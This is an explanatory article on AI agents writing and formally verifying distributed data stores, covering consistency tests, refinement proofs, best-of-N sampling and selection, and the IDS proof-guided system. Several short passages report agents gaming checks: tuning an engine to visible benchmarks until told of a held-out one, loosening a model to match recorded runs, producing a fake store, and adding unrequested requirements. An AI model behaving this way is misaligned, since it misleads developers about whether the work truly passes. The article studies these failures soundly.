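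They treat made-up requirements as a separate problem. An agent might decide, for instance, that the store should delete entries older than thirty days, although nobody asked for that. A short paragraph rules out few such additions. Deleting old entries could even look reasonable, because Codex must keep its program's state bounded.

Some cases are harder to classify. *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* describes an agent that spent a month speeding up a regular-expression engine, a program that searches text for patterns. The agent had access to a public set of benchmarks, and the engine became heavily tuned to them. When the developers warned the agent that they also had a separate benchmark held back for checking, it generalised its optimisations enough for the engine to do passably on that one too. Tuning a program to the benchmark you were given isn't obviously cheating,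 and the post doesn't say the engine returned wrong matches. But the developers wanted the engine to be fast in general, and the agent pursued that only after they told it they would measure it.

Codex's failures on the four consistency properties look more like misreadings or design errors, because the comparison had no speed target that returning stale data could have helped meet. Clarifying questions could help with such failures. They would have helped less with the fake data store, because an agent that asked whether the store should keep its clients' data would already have identified the missing requirement. Tests with unpredictable values would have caught the fake store even if nobody had thought to ask that question.

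## How the adversarial scenario and the proof judge a program

The adversarial scenario supplies the awkward message order needed to catch a replica that answers a read too early. Unpredictable test values wouldn't catch this error. Agarwal and colleagues ran each selected program through one fixed scenario with several clients. They attempted a refinement proof only for programs that passed, because a proof attempt takes much more work than a test run.

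At every read or write in the scenario, the program under test either accepts the operation or makes it wait. The program fails if it accepts even one operation that the formal specification rejects.

### A causal-consistency trace

Agarwal and colleagues don't print their scenarios, so the trace below is only an illustration. It uses two keys, x and y. "Ana 2" means Ana's second write.

| Step | Operation | Earlier writes involved |
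|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana writes x = 1 | None |
| 2 | Ana writes x = 2 | The write carries Ana 1 |
| 3 | Ben reads x = 2 | Ben collects Ana 1 and Ana 2 |
| 4 | Ben writes y = 3 | The write carries Ana 1 and Ana 2 |
| 5 | Cara reads y = 3 | Cara collects Ana 1, Ana 2 and Ben 1 |
| 6 | Cara asks for x at a replica that still holds x = 1 | The replica's record for x contains only Ana 1 |

In the causal-consistency specification, each stored value comes with a list of the writes it may depend on. A client that reads the value collects this list and the value's own label, then attaches everything it has collected to its next write. Cara has never read x, but her client already has a record of Ana's second write from reading y.

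At step 6 the guard compares two sets of writes to x. The replica has {Ana 1} and Cara has {Ana 1, Ana 2}. The replica may not answer if its set is a smaller part of a set the client already has, so Cara has to wait. Once x = 2 arrives, the two sets are equal and the replica may answer. (The guard's other condition protects a client's own writes, and Cara has made none.)

A last-write-wins store would return x = 1 at once, because its replica has received no other value for x to compare it with. But Cara has already seen a write that Ben made after reading x = 2. The specification therefore does not allow her to read x = 1, and the program fails.

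The same trace could miss another textbook mistake, the faulty vector-clock design described earlier. If y = 3 carries Ben's counters, Cara's software has a count of two writes by Ana, while the replica's counter for Ana is still 1. The scenario would expose the flaw only if Ana made a third write, to some other key, and that write arrived before x = 2.

The trace needs two writes to x because this guard has the same gap as the one for monotonic reads. If the replica had received neither write, the guard would let it return the blank starting value. Cara would then see y = 3 and no x at all. The English paragraph forbids this, but a scenario scored against this guard could not count it as a failure.

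### What a pass leaves open

A program that refused every read and write would pass any scenario of this kind, since it would never accept a forbidden operation. Testers can't penalise every refusal, because making Cara wait at step 6 is correct. The instruction against stubs is meant to exclude such programs, and Agarwal and colleagues' main system also automatically audits for them.

One remedy is to deliver every message and then require an answer. But even the idealised store for read-your-writes would fail this test if Ana's two writes arrived in the wrong order.

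A single scenario also tests only one order of message delivery, and even ten messages can reach a replica in millions of orders. Many of those orders make no difference to any client, but the tester has to guess which ones do.

Even a large number of random tests can miss a rare fault. If a program goes wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, it passes k independent random tests with probability (1 − ε)^k, as Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues point out in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*. If a fault affects one input in 10,000, a thousand tests miss it about 90% of the time, and reducing that to 5% would take roughly 30,000 tests. A well-chosen scenario is much better at catching the mistakes its designer had in mind, but not others.

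### What the proof establishes

The refinement proof establishes trace inclusion, Agarwal and colleagues' term for a property that compares external histories. An external history lists the writes clients issue and the reads they complete, with the values returned. It omits what happens inside the replicas.

The program and the specification start from the same client programs. Trace inclusion holds if, for every history h₂ the program can produce, the specification can produce a history h₁ with the same external part, written ext(h₁) = ext(h₂). The specification may deliver its messages in a different order, as long as the behavior visible to the clients is the same.

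The program has infinitely many possible runs, so nobody can check them one by one. Agarwal and colleagues use forward simulation, which pairs states of the program with states of the idealised store. The proof shows that the two starting states form a pair, and that whenever the program takes a step from a paired state, the idealised store can take a matching step so that the resulting states also form a pair. Every run of the program, however long, therefore has a matching run of the specification.

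For example, the idealised store for monotonic writes keeps the full set of Ana's writes that it has applied to a key, while the expert's reference store keeps only a count. Each new write carries the number of earlier writes Ana has made to that key, and the replica accepts it only if that number equals its count. A natural way to pair the two stores' states is to require that the count equal the size of the set.

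Suppose both stores have applied "draft", so the count is 1 and the set is {1}. "Final" arrives carrying the number 1. The reference store accepts it because the numbers match, and the idealised store accepts it because write 1 is in its set. The count is now 2 and the set is {1, 2}, which is again a pair.

This pairing is too weak. A count of 1 also matches the set {2}, and from there the reference store would accept write 2 while the idealised store was still waiting for write 1. That state can never occur because the set never has gaps, but the proof has to show this. A fact that holds in every reachable state is called an invariant, and finding the right ones is much of the work of writing the proof. For the monotonic-writes store that Agarwal and colleagues' own system produced, the proof is 627 lines long and the program is 95.

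A refinement proof doesn't show that the replicas ever agree. Agarwal and colleagues define that property separately as convergence, which requires all replicas to give the same answer to the same request once no messages are in transit. Neither check in the comparison tests this. In the read-your-writes specification, a replica keeps whichever write arrived last. If writes by Ana and Ben to the same key reach two replicas in opposite orders, the replicas can disagree until someone writes to that key again. A program that behaves this way can still have a valid proof.

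### Passing the scenario without a proof

The two monotonic-writes programs that passed the scenario without getting a proof may be wrong on some history that the scenario didn't include. The rule about bounded state could easily lead to such a fault. Suppose a replica stores only the last eight clients to write to a key and treats every other client as up to date. It would work correctly with three clients, but with nine it could discard the record of one and then accept that client's sixth write before the fifth.

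The programs may also be correct but too hard for the prover to verify. Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write programs for 189 small tasks in Lean, then asked it to prove each test-passing program right or wrong, with up to 50 attempts each way. It managed neither for 113 programs. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of these are probably correct. Agarwal and colleagues' system later produced programs with finished proofs for 176 of the same 189 tasks. That system wrote its own programs, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the earlier prover missed many proofs that exist.

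The proof method could be a third obstacle. Clients can't tell when a last-write-wins replica skips "draft", so the store appears to satisfy trace inclusion for monotonic writes. But Agarwal and colleagues describe a simulation in which each program step corresponds to one specification step. When the program applies "final", the idealised store would need two steps, "draft" and then "final". A simulation that allowed several specification steps per program step could handle this, but a prover that stuck to one-for-one matching would fail to verify a harmless program.

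### What people still have to trust

People who rely on a proved store have to trust Rocq's core checker, the OCaml translation and tools, the message-passing runtime and the hardware. Agarwal and colleagues note that earlier verified stores depended on the same things.

Systems with machine-checked proofs can still have bugs in the unproved parts that the proofs depend on. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three such systems. They found 16, of which two were in specifications, three in verification tools, and 11 in the thin layer connecting the proved code to the network and the disk. They found none in the proved protocols, whereas mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs.

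One of the three systems was Chapar, the causally consistent store whose specification Agarwal and colleagues reused. It failed on a trace much like the one above. One client wrote "NA" and then "Request" under one key. A second client read "Request" and wrote "Reply" under another key. The network then delivered the packet containing "NA" a second time, and the server applied it again, so a third client read "Reply" under the second key and then "NA" under the first. The proved algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the servers communicated over UDP, which can lose, repeat and reorder packets.

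Agarwal and colleagues ran their benchmarks on a UDP runtime modelled on Chapar's. They mention patching a socket bug but don't say whether the runtime filters duplicates. If it doesn't, the printed causal-consistency guard would still reject this particular duplicate, because the old write is already on the new write's list. The printed monotonic-writes specification would accept a repeated "draft" after "final", although the expert's reference store would reject it because the count no longer matches.

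Translation can also add faults that the proof doesn't rule out. In Verdi, another of the three systems, OCaml code generated from a proved function ran out of stack memory when one replica had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function was logically correct, but the proof didn't cover memory use.

Recent AI-assisted software shows a similar pattern. Claude Code contributed to lean-zip, a compression library, in about 660 sessions, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). The library's main theorem is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for every input below a size limit. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on the library by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. In 105 million runs, the fuzzing found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it did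 find a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime and a way to make an unproved part of the library stop working.

The proof checker itself can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made Lean display a bogus, very short proof of the theorem as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Agarwal and colleagues used Rocq for the data stores, so this bug doesn't affect their result, but Rocq could also have bugs.

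### Other ways to attack distributed code

Testing the whole running system can check the parts that a proof leaves out. *When Agents Implement Systems* (2026) describes a Claude agent that built a data system with several components from a detailed specification. The agent introduced system-level defects, which it then had to diagnose and fix. A test of one function won't show, for instance, whether two processes end up with the same configuration.

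For distributed systems, testers can inject faults while clients work and then examine the recorded history, without having to predict each answer. In the Chapar test, the three clients' reads and writes were enough to show that causal consistency had failed. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that repeats and reorders packets, interrupts disk writes and produces false system errors. Their whole testing kit could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

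Lim and two co-authors at Antithesis, which sells a testing platform, report a 2026 series of tests on Raft, a protocol that lets several machines agree on one order of commands. They ran three machines in a simulator that injects faults, sent random commands, and had each machine keep a running hash, a short fingerprint of all the commands it had applied so far. If two machines have applied the same number of commands but their hashes differ, they have applied different commands or applied them in a different order.

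With this simple check, Antithesis found bugs in every Raft implementation it tested, and network faults alone were enough to trigger them. Raft has a formal specification and a machine-checked proof, but the bugs were in code that people had written to implement it. In HashiCorp's version, the developers had moved routine "still alive" messages to a separate thread, presumably for speed. The protocol assumes that a machine finishes one operation before starting another, and breaking that assumption allowed two machines to commit different commands at the same position. Antithesis has an obvious interest in such findings, but it published its test code with the bug report.

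The testers also switched the faults off and checked that the machines started making progress again. This check exposed two ways HashiCorp's version could get stuck. A store that refused everything would fail this kind of check, although it would pass the adversarial scenario.

Model checking, which found most of the bugs reported in *Specula*, explores the possible orders systematically. AI agents write the models there, and for one module the checker visited 393 million distinct states. But half of the violating sequences that model checking found had nine steps or fewer, and 90% had at most 18. Short scenarios can therefore expose many serious bugs if a person or program finds the right ones.

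The weak point is that the model may not match the code. Specula compares the model with recorded runs of the real system, but its agents sometimes removed a mismatch by loosening the model until it allowed the recorded run. Checking the loosened model against the protocol's basic rules exposes such changes. Specula also tries to reproduce each violation in the real code. A typical system took 3.7 hours and $57, whereas such models used to require months of expert work. Finding no violations doesn't prove that the code is correct.

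Model checking would suit the three undecided programs in the comparison. They are probably short, since the simpler stores that Agarwal and colleagues' system wrote run to about a hundred lines each, excluding proofs. A checker could try every message order for, say, three clients, two keys and a few writes each. Any violation would show the program is wrong, but the search could miss a fault that appears only with nine clients.

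## What one hundred candidates cost and buy

The scenario and the proof checked only the program that Codex submitted, which it chose from a hundred it had written for each property in each setting. Researchers call this best-of-N sampling, with N = 100 here. The model generates N candidates, a filter removes those that don't compile or that fail the available tests, and a selector picks the answer from the rest.

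Agarwal and colleagues ran the hundred sessions separately, so no session had access to another's work. Codex also selected the candidate it rated best, and it could compile and test the candidates before choosing.

### The chance that the pool contains a right program

Suppose each candidate is right with probability p, regardless of how the others turn out. All N are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one is right is

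1 − (1 − p)^N

If each candidate independently has a 1% chance of being right, a pool of one hundred has a 63% chance of containing at least one right program. Such pools contain one right program on average, but some contain two or three and others none. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 300 candidates. If each candidate has only a 0.1% chance of being right, a pool of one hundred has a less than 10% chance of containing a right one.

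In practice nobody knows p, so researchers estimate it by generating n candidates, grading all of them and counting the c that are right. The standard estimate of the chance that k candidates include a right one, known as pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k that contain no correct program. If 2 of 100 candidates are correct, a group of ten includes at least one of them 19.1% of the time. Putting 2% into the earlier formula gives 18.3%. That shortcut underestimates the chance on average, while the pass@k estimate is correct on average. However, the pass@k estimate needs more than k candidates, because with k = n = 100 there is only one possible group and the result is either 0 or 1.

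Pass@k counts a success whenever a right program is in the pool, as if someone could always recognise it.

### Why the submitted program does worse

Suppose every correct program passes the tests, but so do 10% of the incorrect ones. With p still at 1%, a typical pool of 100 has one correct program and 99 incorrect ones, about ten of which pass. Picking at random from the roughly eleven programs that pass gives a correct one about 9% of the time, even though the pool contains at least one correct program 63% of the time.

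Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a selector that picks at random among the survivors:

S = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

In this formula, a is the chance that a candidate is right and passes (0.01 in the example), and s is the chance that it passes (0.109). The first factor is the share of passing programs that are right, which is 9.2% here and does not rise with more candidates. The second factor is the chance that at least one candidate passes, which is almost 100% with a hundred candidates.

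The table applies the formula to different tests, with 1% of candidates right throughout.

| Wrong programs that pass the tests | 1 candidate | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 61% | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 44% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 6% | 9% | 9% |

With the weakest tests, the first ten candidates raise the success rate to 6%, and the next ninety raise it only to 9%. Better tests help far more than extra candidates. When the share of wrong programs that pass falls from 10% to 1%, the success rate with a hundred candidates rises from 9% to 44%.

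Codex chose the program it thought best, which should beat a random pick if its judgment is better than chance. For selectors that submit the highest-scoring candidate, Iyengar shows that the ceiling is the share of correct answers among the very top scores, which can be higher or lower than the share among all surviving candidates. One scoring system reached 86% to 93% on mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for language-model judges. On hard science questions it reached only about 43%, which was worse than asking a single judge once.

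Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan had already found a limit to repeated sampling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They filtered short Python functions with a benchmark's ordinary tests, then graded those that passed with a much larger set. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. The researchers also accounted for the harm a wrong program might do. When they set the penalty for a wrong answer at four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted.

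False passes also become more common as the attempts go on. Easy tasks yield a correct program within a few tries, so a program that first passes on a late try probably belongs to a hard task. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. If tests let through 1% of wrong programs, one in a hundred wrong candidates will pass on average, so a single pass among a hundred candidates is weak evidence that the program is correct.

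Iyengar found that wrong programs from newer models pass the ordinary tests more often, with the rate rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models produce more false passes, because Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model gets 10 programs in 100 right and 5% of its wrong ones pass. About 31% of its passing programs are then wrong. If a strong model gets 90 right and 30% of its wrong ones pass, only about 3% of its passing programs are wrong, because it writes far fewer wrong programs.

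### A hundred copies of one mistake

The 63% figure assumes that the model has the same 1% chance of success on every task. Suppose instead that Codex gets 10% of its programs right on one property in ten and none right on the rest. Its average is still 1%, but a hundred candidates would solve only about 10% of the properties, because they would almost always include a right program for the one property in ten and never for the rest. If the model produces the same wrong textbook design every time, generating a hundred candidates is no better than generating one.

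In practice, extra tries help less than the simple formula predicts. Llama-3-8B solves problems in Iyengar's mathematics set 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would have a 96% chance of solving one within ten tries. The chance calculated from the measured rates is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

The gap can be even wider for code. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small relative of the model in the data-store comparison, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with hidden tests. One attempt solved 67.0% of them. If each attempt had an independent 67.0% chance of success on every issue, at least one of eight attempts would succeed more than 99.9% of the time. In fact, eight attempts solved 79.0% of the issues,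 and sixteen solved 79.2%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call the tasks that a model has no chance of solving its blind spots, and more sampling from the same model can't reduce them.

Using different models helps less than it would if their programs failed independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-launch decision program from an English specification. The new study used 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an entry test. On a million random inputs, two or more of those programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

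Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. The task is to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. These programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. Like last-write-wins, this is a familiar method for a slightly different problem. When the points are almost in a line, the circle through them is enormous, while the smallest one that contains them is only as wide as the distance between the outer two.

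Ron and colleagues' results partly support sampling. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, including every Codex program that passed the entry test. Majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But each combination produced only one program, so the experiment doesn't show how much a hundred programs from one model would overlap.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested that more directly in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), using twelve models and 224 contest problems. Majority voting among five programs from a mix of models gave 44% of the benefit expected if failures were independent, and voting among five from a single model gave 24%. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as inputs at the largest allowed size. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference.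 Most of these models were small or old, and voting on outputs isn't the same as choosing one program, so the percentages don't carry over to Codex. Still, the edge-case result is worrying for replicated stores, whose bugs mostly appear under unusual message orders.

### How well a selector can choose

Sunkaraneni and colleagues' selector used language-model critics to reject patches and then compared the remaining ones in pairs, without seeing the hidden tests. It solved 76.4% of the issues, while a perfect selector would have solved 79.0%. Of the 118 issues it missed, 105 had no correct patch among the eight candidates, and only 13 had a correct patch that it didn't pick.

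Selection was a bigger problem in other recent work on code. *FunDM* (2026) describes 100 repository tasks, nearly all with eight agent runs each, and every task had at least one successful run and one failed run. Choosing a run at random solved 54.9 tasks on average, a language-model judge solved 74, and a perfect selector would have solved all 100. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), the larger of two models solved 37.1% of a set of contest problems when one of its programs was chosen at random. Perfect selection would have raised this to 55.6% with eight programs and 62.1% with 64, so most of the possible gain came from the first eight.

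Selection also depends on what the selector knows. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave a selector access to the code repository, its success rate rose from 67.0% to 69.6% on the same patches. The formal specification could have helped Codex in the same way in the data-store comparison. It describes a complete idealised store, so Codex could in principle have run each candidate beside it and looked for reads that the idealised store would not allow. A selector with only the plain-language paragraph has to decide for itself what counts as a mistake.

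Codex also had to judge programs written by the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often make the same errors, especially when they come from the same developer. If Codex wrongly treated last-write-wins as satisfying monotonic reads when it wrote a program, it may well have made the same error when it chose one.

Asking several judges doesn't reliably fix this. In Iyengar's mathematics data, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges, and using the majority of nine judgments instead of a single one changed the final success rate by at most 0.3 points. On the science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, using nine judgments raised the rate by as much as 4.8 points.

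Another popular signal is agreement among the candidates. The selector in *CliffCompaction* (2026) favours code changes partly by how much they overlap with other attempts at the same task. This works when correct answers resemble each other more than wrong ones do. If sixty of the hundred data stores wrongly used last-write-wins, the selector would favour one of those.

A selector's own tests can make a candidate look better or worse than it is. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents improved other agents and used 10 to 50 visible test cases to choose the best version. The chosen versions gained 13.1 points on those cases but only 1.8 on hidden ones. In nine of the 25 runs, the chosen version improved on the visible cases but got worse on the hidden ones.

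Tests can also be too strict. In one batch from *VerifierBench* (2026), between 68 and 75 of 222 model-written checkers rejected every answer, including the right ones. Such checkers can't help a selector choose between candidates. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects found while building and auditing a benchmark's checks, 24 of which also denied credit to correct work.

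A more promising approach is to search for inputs on which the candidates produce different outputs, as TiCoder does with its questions to the user. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) uses an AI agent to do this search for contest programs.

### What the hundred candidates cost

Agarwal and colleagues report the cost of the model's tokens for each set of a hundred programs, including the selection pass.

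| Property | With the specification | With the paragraph | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-your-writes | $30.50 | $25.77 | 15.5% |
| Monotonic writes | $32.10 | $27.33 | 14.9% |
| Monotonic reads | $35.20 | $29.91 | 15.0% |
| Causal consistency | $47.80 | $40.79 | 14.7% |
| Total | $145.60 | $123.80 | 15.0% |

Each candidate therefore cost about 36 cents with the specification and 31 cents with the paragraph, including its share of the selection pass.

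The most likely reason for the saving is the shorter prompt. A coding agent's model usually processes its instructions again at every step, so a long specification adds to the cost each time. The saving also grows with the length of the specification, from about $4.75 for the two shortest to $7.01 for the longest. But Agarwal and colleagues don't break down the cost, and Codex may instead have worked longer when it had more detail to satisfy.

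Prompt length can't explain all the differences in cost. In the paragraph-only setting, causal consistency cost 58% more than read-your-writes, although Codex got the same interface both times and neither description was longer than two sentences. Codex evidently did more work on the harder property but still submitted a wrong program.

Saving $5 to $7 per property would rarely be a reason to choose one kind of prompt over the other, since an expert's time costs far more. The number of candidates affects the bill more than the kind of prompt does. Ten candidates with the specification would have cost about $3.64, and would have given two-thirds of the benefit if Codex's tests were as weak as those in the bottom row of the earlier table. Sunkaraneni and colleagues spent $0.97 per issue on a version of their system that solved 75.5% of issues with eight patches, but their tasks are too different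 for the prices to be directly comparable.

These costs also leave out the refinement proofs. The $30.50 for read-your-writes bought a program that turned out to be provable, and the proof cost extra. (Agarwal and colleagues' own system, which delivers the program and the proof together, cost a median of $52 for that property.)

### What the ungraded programs could reveal

Nobody knows whether the ungraded candidates included any correct programs. This matters most for monotonic reads and causal consistency, where all four selected programs failed the scenario. Running the scenario on all 400 candidates for these two properties would help show what went wrong.

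If none of the hundred candidates in a set passed, the problem would lie in generation, because even a better selector would have no passing program to choose. Generating another hundred would probably waste money. The true pass rate would probably be below 3%, since a model with a 3% pass rate would fail a hundred times in a row less than 5% of the time. The fix would have to change what Codex writes, perhaps with a different model, a warning about last-write-wins, or feedback from failed proofs.

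If some candidates passed the scenario and Codex chose one that didn't, its selection would be at least partly to blame. If thirty of the hundred passed, a random choice would have had a 30% chance of passing, and Codex's judgment would look poor. Someone would still have to try to prove the passing candidates correct or test them with more message orders.

For read-your-writes and monotonic writes, where the selected programs passed, counting how many of the hundred passed would show whether the other ninety-nine were needed. If 95 passed, one session costing about 30 cents would nearly always have done as well on this test. Grouping the programs by design would also help, because a hundred programs that share three designs explore much less than a hundred different designs would.

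Another cheap experiment would show whether the specification helps Codex write programs, choose among them, or both. Codex could choose among the programs written from the paragraph alone when given the specification, and among those written with the specification when given only the paragraph. If the specification improved the choice among programs written from English, developers could keep prompting in English and use the specification only to choose among the results.

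A proof would be the strictest filter. Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers from their ceiling because a wrong program can't pass one. A proof search may still miss right programs. If 1% of candidates were right and the search found proofs for half of those, a hundred independent candidates would yield at least one proved program 39% of the time. That is well below the 63% chance that at least one candidate is right, but every program that passed would satisfy the specification. The drawback is the computation needed to attempt a hundred proofs, most of them for wrong programs, which can't be proved. A failed search may not show that the program is wrong, so each search could run until it has used its whole compute budget.

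## Writing the program and its proof together

A proof search can fail on a correct program when the way the program stores its data makes the proof too hard. Agarwal and colleagues designed their main system, Inductive Deductive Synthesis (IDS), to start the proof while the program is still incomplete, so that a stuck proof can lead to a change in the program.

### Filling in a program step by step

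IDS starts from the formal specification and the same seven-function interface as the sampling experiment. A writing agent, a session of Codex or Claude Code, develops the program and the proof together, leaving a marked hole for anything it hasn't written yet. Rocq accepts a file with holes as long as the rest is consistent, so the agent can check its work from the start.

At each step, the agent can define a data type or part of a function, prove a statement it had left open, or break a difficult statement into smaller ones. These smaller statements, called lemmas, start as holes that the agent can use in the larger proof immediately and prove later.

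Rocq checks the result after every step, which takes about four seconds for the Chapar specification. If the check fails, the agent receives the error message, the statement it was trying to prove and the facts available at that point. It can repair the step with a different argument or, as instructed when the same error comes up three or more times, revert to an earlier version and try another approach. It may not change the specification or add assumptions, and it can't finish until it has filled every hole. An automatic audit then rejects programs that satisfy the specification trivially.

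Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the process with a small function called `all_less_than`. Given a list of natural numbers and a bound n, it must return true if every number in the list is less than n, and false otherwise. The agent builds it like this:

1. It splits the problem into empty and non-empty lists, with an unproved lemma for each.
2. For an empty list, it returns true and proves the lemma, since there is no number that could be too large.
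3. For a non-empty list, it compares the first number with n, which leaves two smaller holes.
4. If the first number is less than n, the function goes on to check the rest of the list. The agent proves that this is right.
5. If the first number is not less than n, the agent again makes the function check the rest of the list.

Step 5 is a mistake, because the function now skips any number that is too large. The program still compiles, but the proof fails. The agent would have to show that the answer for the rest of the list is also the answer for the whole list. This does not hold for the list [5] and the bound 3, because the function skips the 5 and returns true when the correct answer is false. After Rocq rejects the proof, the agent changes this branch to return false and completes the proof.

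A simple test would have caught this mistake too, so the method is more useful for data stores, whose faults can depend on a rare order of messages. Rocq's error message shows what remains unproved but doesn't give a counterexample like [5], so the agent has to work out whether the unproved statement is false or just needs a better argument.

### Changing the design when a proof stalls

A separate planning agent intervenes when the writing agent stops making progress. After ten consecutive checks without progress, the planning agent reads the open lemmas and the latest error, then suggests smaller lemmas and ways to prove them. After twenty, it reads the record of every design tried so far and why each failed, then writes a plan for a new design, which a fresh writing agent starts from.

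Chapar's version of causal consistency needed both kinds of help. The hardest part of the proof is showing that when a replica applies a message, it has already applied every update the message depends on. In the system's first design, each replica kept its whole state as one object, much as the specification does, so the proof had to cover every message in transit at every replica at once, and it stalled.

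The planning agent switched to a design that keeps a separate entry for each key. Each entry records the value's sender and the earlier writes the value depends on. The planning agent then divided the difficult lemma into smaller ones about single messages, single entries and single replicas, and the writing agent proved those.

Monotonic reads also needed a redesign. The first design copied the specification's layout, and the proof stalled. The new design kept one entry for each key-writer pair and overwrote it with each new write. The proof for a write then split into four manageable cases, depending on whether the key and the client were each the same or different.

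These changes also made some stores faster, because the new layouts didn't grow with every operation. The Chapar store handled up to three times as many operations per second as a published, verified one. For monotonic writes, the expert's reference store never finished the benchmark within the three-minute limit, while the IDS store reached 152,000 operations per second. IDS also receives benchmark results while it works, and Agarwal and colleagues found that this feedback made its stores 1.42 times faster on average.

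### Results on the seven specifications

Agarwal and colleagues compared IDS with Codex and Claude Code working alone. All three had to write both the program and the proof. Codex and Claude Code had the same prompt as IDS's writing agent, the same budget and the same access to Rocq. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded.

| Specification | Codex | Claude Code | IDS | Median cost of an IDS run |
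|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-your-writes | 3 | 3 | 3 | $52 |
| Monotonic writes | 2 | 3 | 3 | $58 |
| Both of the above combined | 0 | 1 | 3 | $93 |
| Monotonic reads | 0 | 0 | 3 | $102 |
| Causal consistency | 0 | 0 | 2 | $155 |
| Labelled causal consistency | 0 | 0 | 3 | $136 |
| Chapar causal consistency | 0 | 0 | 3 | $148 |

(In labelled causal consistency, each client subscribes to certain topics, and the store enforces causal order only for those.)

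IDS solved all seven specifications, while Codex and Claude Code solved two each. A specification counted as solved if at least two of three runs succeeded. The only IDS run to fail ran out of budget. Agarwal and colleagues report that the original human-written verification of Chapar took 9 to 12 months, while IDS took 10 hours.

The comparison with Codex is more informative because IDS mainly used Codex with GPT-5.4 as its own writing agent, so the difference comes mostly from the system around the model. Claude Code ran Opus 4.6, which is also no longer a leading model, and newer agents might need less support from such a system.

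### Which parts of the system matter

Agarwal and colleagues then removed or changed one part of IDS at a time and ran each version three times on every specification.

| Version of IDS | Successful runs out of 21 | Specifications solved |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 20 | 7 |
| No proof-writing tips in the prompt | 19 | 7 |
| No new designs from the planning agent | 8 | 3 |
| No suggested lemmas from the planning agent | 5 | 2 |
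| Program finished before the proof starts | 4 | 1 |
| "Accepted" or "rejected" instead of error messages | 1 | 0 |

Replacing Rocq's error messages with a bare "accepted" or "rejected" lowered the success rate the most. The agent succeeded in one of three runs on the read-your-writes specification and in none on the others. Removing the proof-writing tips barely changed the success rate. The agent worked out the necessary techniques from the error messages, although the average cost rose from $106 to $144.

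Finishing the program before starting the proof was almost as harmful. Only read-your-writes still succeeded in most runs. On Chapar, this version committed to the design closest to the specification, which the complete system had abandoned when its proof got stuck.

Starting from a finished program is less of a problem when the program is well designed. Claude Code proved four of the seven stores that IDS had designed, but solved only two specifications when it also had to write the programs. On monotonic reads, it succeeded in two of three runs when given the finished store, up from none of three without it. It still did not prove the stores for the causal specifications, even though their designs were provable.

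People have also used agents to verify programs that nobody wrote with a proof in mind. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a proof of xv6, a small operating system kernel used in teaching. The proof took 102 days with Claude Code. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The work exposed 11 bugs in the kernel, so the program still had to change before the proof could succeed.

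Starting from a finished program therefore makes the proof harder, but people can overcome this with enough work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall approach and many of the intermediate specifications themselves, and their prompts together were about three times as long as their paper. IDS had no such help, and its time limit was a matter of hours.

An existing proof can help too. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) had Claude Code prove one stage of a compiler correct, using a human-written proof of a closely related stage as a template. Claude Code produced about 7,800 lines of Rocq in around 96 hours, with a human guiding it but writing none of the proof. The earlier proof had taken experts several months.

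### What the verified stores cost

IDS produced a verified store for each of the four properties in the sampling experiment, at costs of $52, $58, $102 and $155. The total was $367, or about $92 per store. Sampling a hundred candidates for each property from the specification cost $145.60, not including the proof attempts, and led to one verified store.

The IDS costs are medians per run, so their $367 total is not what any particular set of four successful runs cost. One of the three runs on causal consistency failed. If the failed run cost as much as the median run, each success on that property cost about $233 on average, and the total for four verified stores is closer to $445.

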